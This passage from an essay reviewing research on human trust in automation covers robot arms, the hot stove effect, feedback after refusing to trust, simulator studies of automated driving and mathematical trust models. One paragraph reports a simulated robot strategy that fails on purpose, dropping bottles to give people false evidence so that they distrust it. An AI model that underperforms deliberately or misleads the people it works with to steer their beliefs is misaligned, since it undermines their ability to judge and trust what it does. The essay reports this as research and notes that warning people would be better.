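That calculation counts a success with a bottle as a success with a glass, which may be wrong, depending on why the arm might fail. Picking up a bottle is good evidence that the arm can pick up a glass if the main danger is that its camera misjudges where objects are. But if the danger is that it grips too hard, even a hundred successes with bottles are hardly any evidence. A cautious newcomer might count each bottle as half a success with a glass, and would then need twelve bottles instead of six.

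People seem to generalise to some extent. Fewer stepped in for the glass after watching the arm handle the other objects, and in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, about a third of a change in belief carried over from one task to the next. But people who faced the glass last had also had time to get used to the procedure, which could have made them more relaxed whatever the arm had done. Chen and colleagues assume in their model that one trust score influences the beliefs about all the objects, so they build in some generalisation rather than test for it. They list the transfer of trust between tasks as future work. A simple test would be to ask people, before and after they watch the arm move the bottles, how likely it is to succeed with a glass.

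People were right to generalise in these experiments because the arm could handle everything. If it had been good with bottles but clumsy with glasses, the same sequence would have encouraged them not to intervene when the arm was about to break a glass.

Chen and colleagues also worked out what a robot should do if it would drop the glass nine times out of ten and could fail on purpose. The plan that earned the most points was to reach for the can first and see whether the person stepped in. If the person did not, the robot would deliberately drop the bottles, so that the person would distrust it by the time it reached for the glass. In simulated runs without human participants, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The plan works only if people would generalise from bottles to glasses. It also gives them false evidence about how well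 the robot handles bottles to lead them to a correct belief about the glass. The researchers chose this method because their robot arm could not talk. A robot that could talk would do better to warn people.

### How low trust preserves itself

Suppose that there are only wine glasses on the table. A newcomer who thinks the arm has a 0.6 chance of success steps in every time, and so never sees it carry a glass. Their estimate will still be 0.6 after a hundred glasses, even if the arm would have carried every one safely. In the data from Chen and colleagues, trust stayed level or fell slightly when people stepped in. A newcomer who overestimates a clumsy arm at 0.8 lets it try, sees glasses break and lowers their estimate. Experience therefore tends to correct people who trust a machine too much, but not those who trust it too little.

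Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones as well. The paper explored the idea that people and organisations may seem averse to risk or change because of how they learn, rather than because of their character. People repeat what has worked and so find out little about the alternatives. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to people who choose an option less often when they think it inferior, but don't avoid it completely. An operator who tries a machine once a month instead of every day may still discover that it is good, but much later.

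Bad luck can have the same effect as a low prior. Someone who starts at 0.8 with a weight of 5 would let the arm take a glass, but if it drops the first one, their estimate falls to 0.67 and they start stepping in. If the arm succeeds 95 per cent of the time, this would happen to one in twenty such people.

The cost of failure makes the problem worse by raising the threshold. Suppose a machine succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and newcomers' estimates of that rate are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Everyone who uses the machine eventually learns the true rate, and nobody else learns anything. At a threshold of 0.5, everyone uses the machine and average trust ends up at 0.95. At a threshold of 0.9, four fifths of the newcomers never try it and average trust ends up at 0.75. A survey taken then would show much lower trust where failure costs more, although the cost had not changed anyone's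 first opinion. Lower trust in high-stakes machines that have been available for some time is therefore poor evidence that high stakes lower prior trust.

#### Feedback after a refusal

Psychologists have tested this explanation on trust between people. In an experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), which the Association for Psychological Science summarises, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants each had €7.50. They generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who then received feedback about every stranger, including the ones they had refused to trust, became less cynical than those who received no feedback or feedback only about strangers they had trusted.

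Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes a competing explanation, that people underestimate others as a precaution because misplaced trust can do serious harm. This resembles Weber's account of why people exaggerate the probability of severe outcomes. But participants in the 2010 experiment underestimated the strangers even when they could earn money by estimating accurately, which should have discouraged a deliberate safety margin. The precaution could still be a habit that people don't notice, so one-sided feedback may not be the whole explanation.

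The comparison with machines is imperfect because a stranger can decide to cheat. Participants also met a different stranger each time, so they were learning about strangers in general rather than one partner. The closest equivalent would be someone who tries many machines and changes their mind about machines as a whole.

The problem disappears if operators can see how well the machine would have done, whether or not they rely on it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer next to the correct one even when they had answered themselves, so a person who never used the AI could still discover that it was good. A hospital could similarly run a diagnostic program in the background and later compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. This is harder when the operator's action changes the outcome. For example, a driver who brakes early never finds out whether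 the car would have braked in time. The operator also has to see the machine do the jobs they would refuse to give it, because watching it move bottles doesn't show whether it can move glasses safely.

A higher cost of failure can have the opposite effect when people can check the machine's output. If the cost leads someone to stop using the machine, they learn less about it and their prior lasts longer. If it leads them to check every answer, they see each success and mistake, and their prior soon becomes irrelevant. The same increase in cost could therefore preserve distrust of a robot that carries glasses but help people get over their distrust of a program that reads scans.

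### The first half hour on the road

Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, sent a questionnaire about trust in automated driving to 90 volunteers and invited the 20 most trustful and the 20 most distrustful. After some practice, each spent about half an hour in a self-driving car on a simulated motorway. Participants could not refuse the automation, because the researchers had disabled manual control so that everyone would see the car deal with the same situations.

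Trust among the distrustful drivers rose by 0.77 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.08 among the trustful ones, but a clear gap remained at the end. On a single question about trusting the system's decisions, the gap went from 1.80 points before the drive to 1.45 after it, which was not a significant change. The gap remained even though distrustful drivers had a better view of the car's good driving, since they spent 43.4 per cent of their time watching the road, compared with 28.3 per cent for trustful drivers.

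Some of the narrowing may have causes other than the drive. When researchers select people for extreme scores, some of those scores are extreme by chance, so the same people tend to score closer to the average the next time. The questions also changed, from automated vehicles in general to the car that participants had just been in. Both problems make the narrowing less certain, but neither explains why a gap remained. The gap might last longer on a real road, where distrustful drivers can take over and so miss the evidence that would reassure them.

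The order of events also affected trust. The car encountered roadworks and a slow truck, and most participants thought the truck was the more critical situation, since the car came within about a second and a half of hitting it. Drivers who met the truck first gained trust only later, while those who met the roadworks first gained trust early and then lost it after the truck. The truck may have made a crash seem more likely as well as more serious, so these results don't isolate the effect of seriousness.

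Kraus et al. tested whether information given before a first drive changes how people react to a fault. In one of their two simulator experiments, some of the 47 participants learned that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors, and practised a malfunction in which the car pulled over and stopped. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode. The warning did not significantly lower trust before the main drive (5.19 out of 7 with it and 5.33 without).

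Some people in each group then experienced a malfunction. Among those without the full explanation, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and recovered to 5.55. Among those who had received it, average trust went from 5.75 to 5.67 to 5.83, with no significant dip. In terms of the Beta model, the explanation may have made people more certain of their estimates without raising or lowering them, so one fault changed them less.

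That reading is tentative, because these groups had only eleven and twelve people, and Kraus et al. did not compare the two dips directly. The informed group had also practised a malfunction, so it is unclear whether the explanation or the practice helped. The fault was also harmless, and people might not forgive a dangerous one so easily, even with a warning.

In the other experiment by Kraus et al., average trust rose from 4.59 before anyone had driven to 4.96 after two practice drives.

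### Where cost could enter the models

Most of the models in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* have no term that lets the cost of failure change a person's starting trust. In an early model by Lee and Moray, trust depends on previous trust, the system's performance and whether a fault occurred. Xu and Dudek's model infers trust from how often a person steps in to correct a robot, but neither the model nor the experiment behind it accounts for risk. In Guo and Yang's model, the starting values differ between people but do not depend on the cost of failure. The more recent model that Biswas and colleagues used has no such term either.

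Some models include payoffs, but only in the decision. A popular starting point has been Busemeyer and Townsend's decision field theory, which describes how a preference builds up while someone deliberates. The person compares the payoffs of automatic and manual control, weighted by how much attention they give to each possible fault. A larger loss from an automation fault shifts the preference towards manual control even if trust stays the same. Chen and colleagues' model is similar, but it has a separate curve for each object, so the curve for the glass could reflect an effect of the cost of failure on belief as easily as the glass being harder to carry.

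The review's measure of risk is based on failures during use, so it is undefined for someone who has never used the machine. The example formula for trust built on this measure multiplies reliance by the relative risk of using the automation and by the automation's share of the lost points. Oddly, this means that for a given amount of reliance, trust rises as the machine fails more.

The fixed expectation in Akash and colleagues' model is a more promising place to include the cost of failure. It stays constant during one interaction but can differ between interactions, so a researcher could lower it as the stakes rise. In the Beta model, a higher cost of failure could lower the starting estimate, or reduce its weight so that experience changes it more easily. It could also make each failure lower trust more. Yang and colleagues found some support for this last possibility. When the aid gave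 wrong advice to people who had first chosen the right picture, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and 3.7 if they kept their original answer. But those whose final answer was wrong had usually switched from a correct answer because of the aid's advice, so they may have blamed the aid for misleading them as well as for the wrong answer.

Researchers running a strict test of whether cost lowers prior trust could tell these possibilities apart by also asking people, as Biswas and colleagues did, what they would believe after one success or one failure. If a higher cost of failure lowers the starting estimate, people's first estimates would be lower. If it gives the prior less weight, the first estimate would stay the same, but either imagined result would move it further. If it only makes failures count for more, the first estimate and the expected reaction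 to a success would stay the same, but an imagined failure would lower the estimate further.
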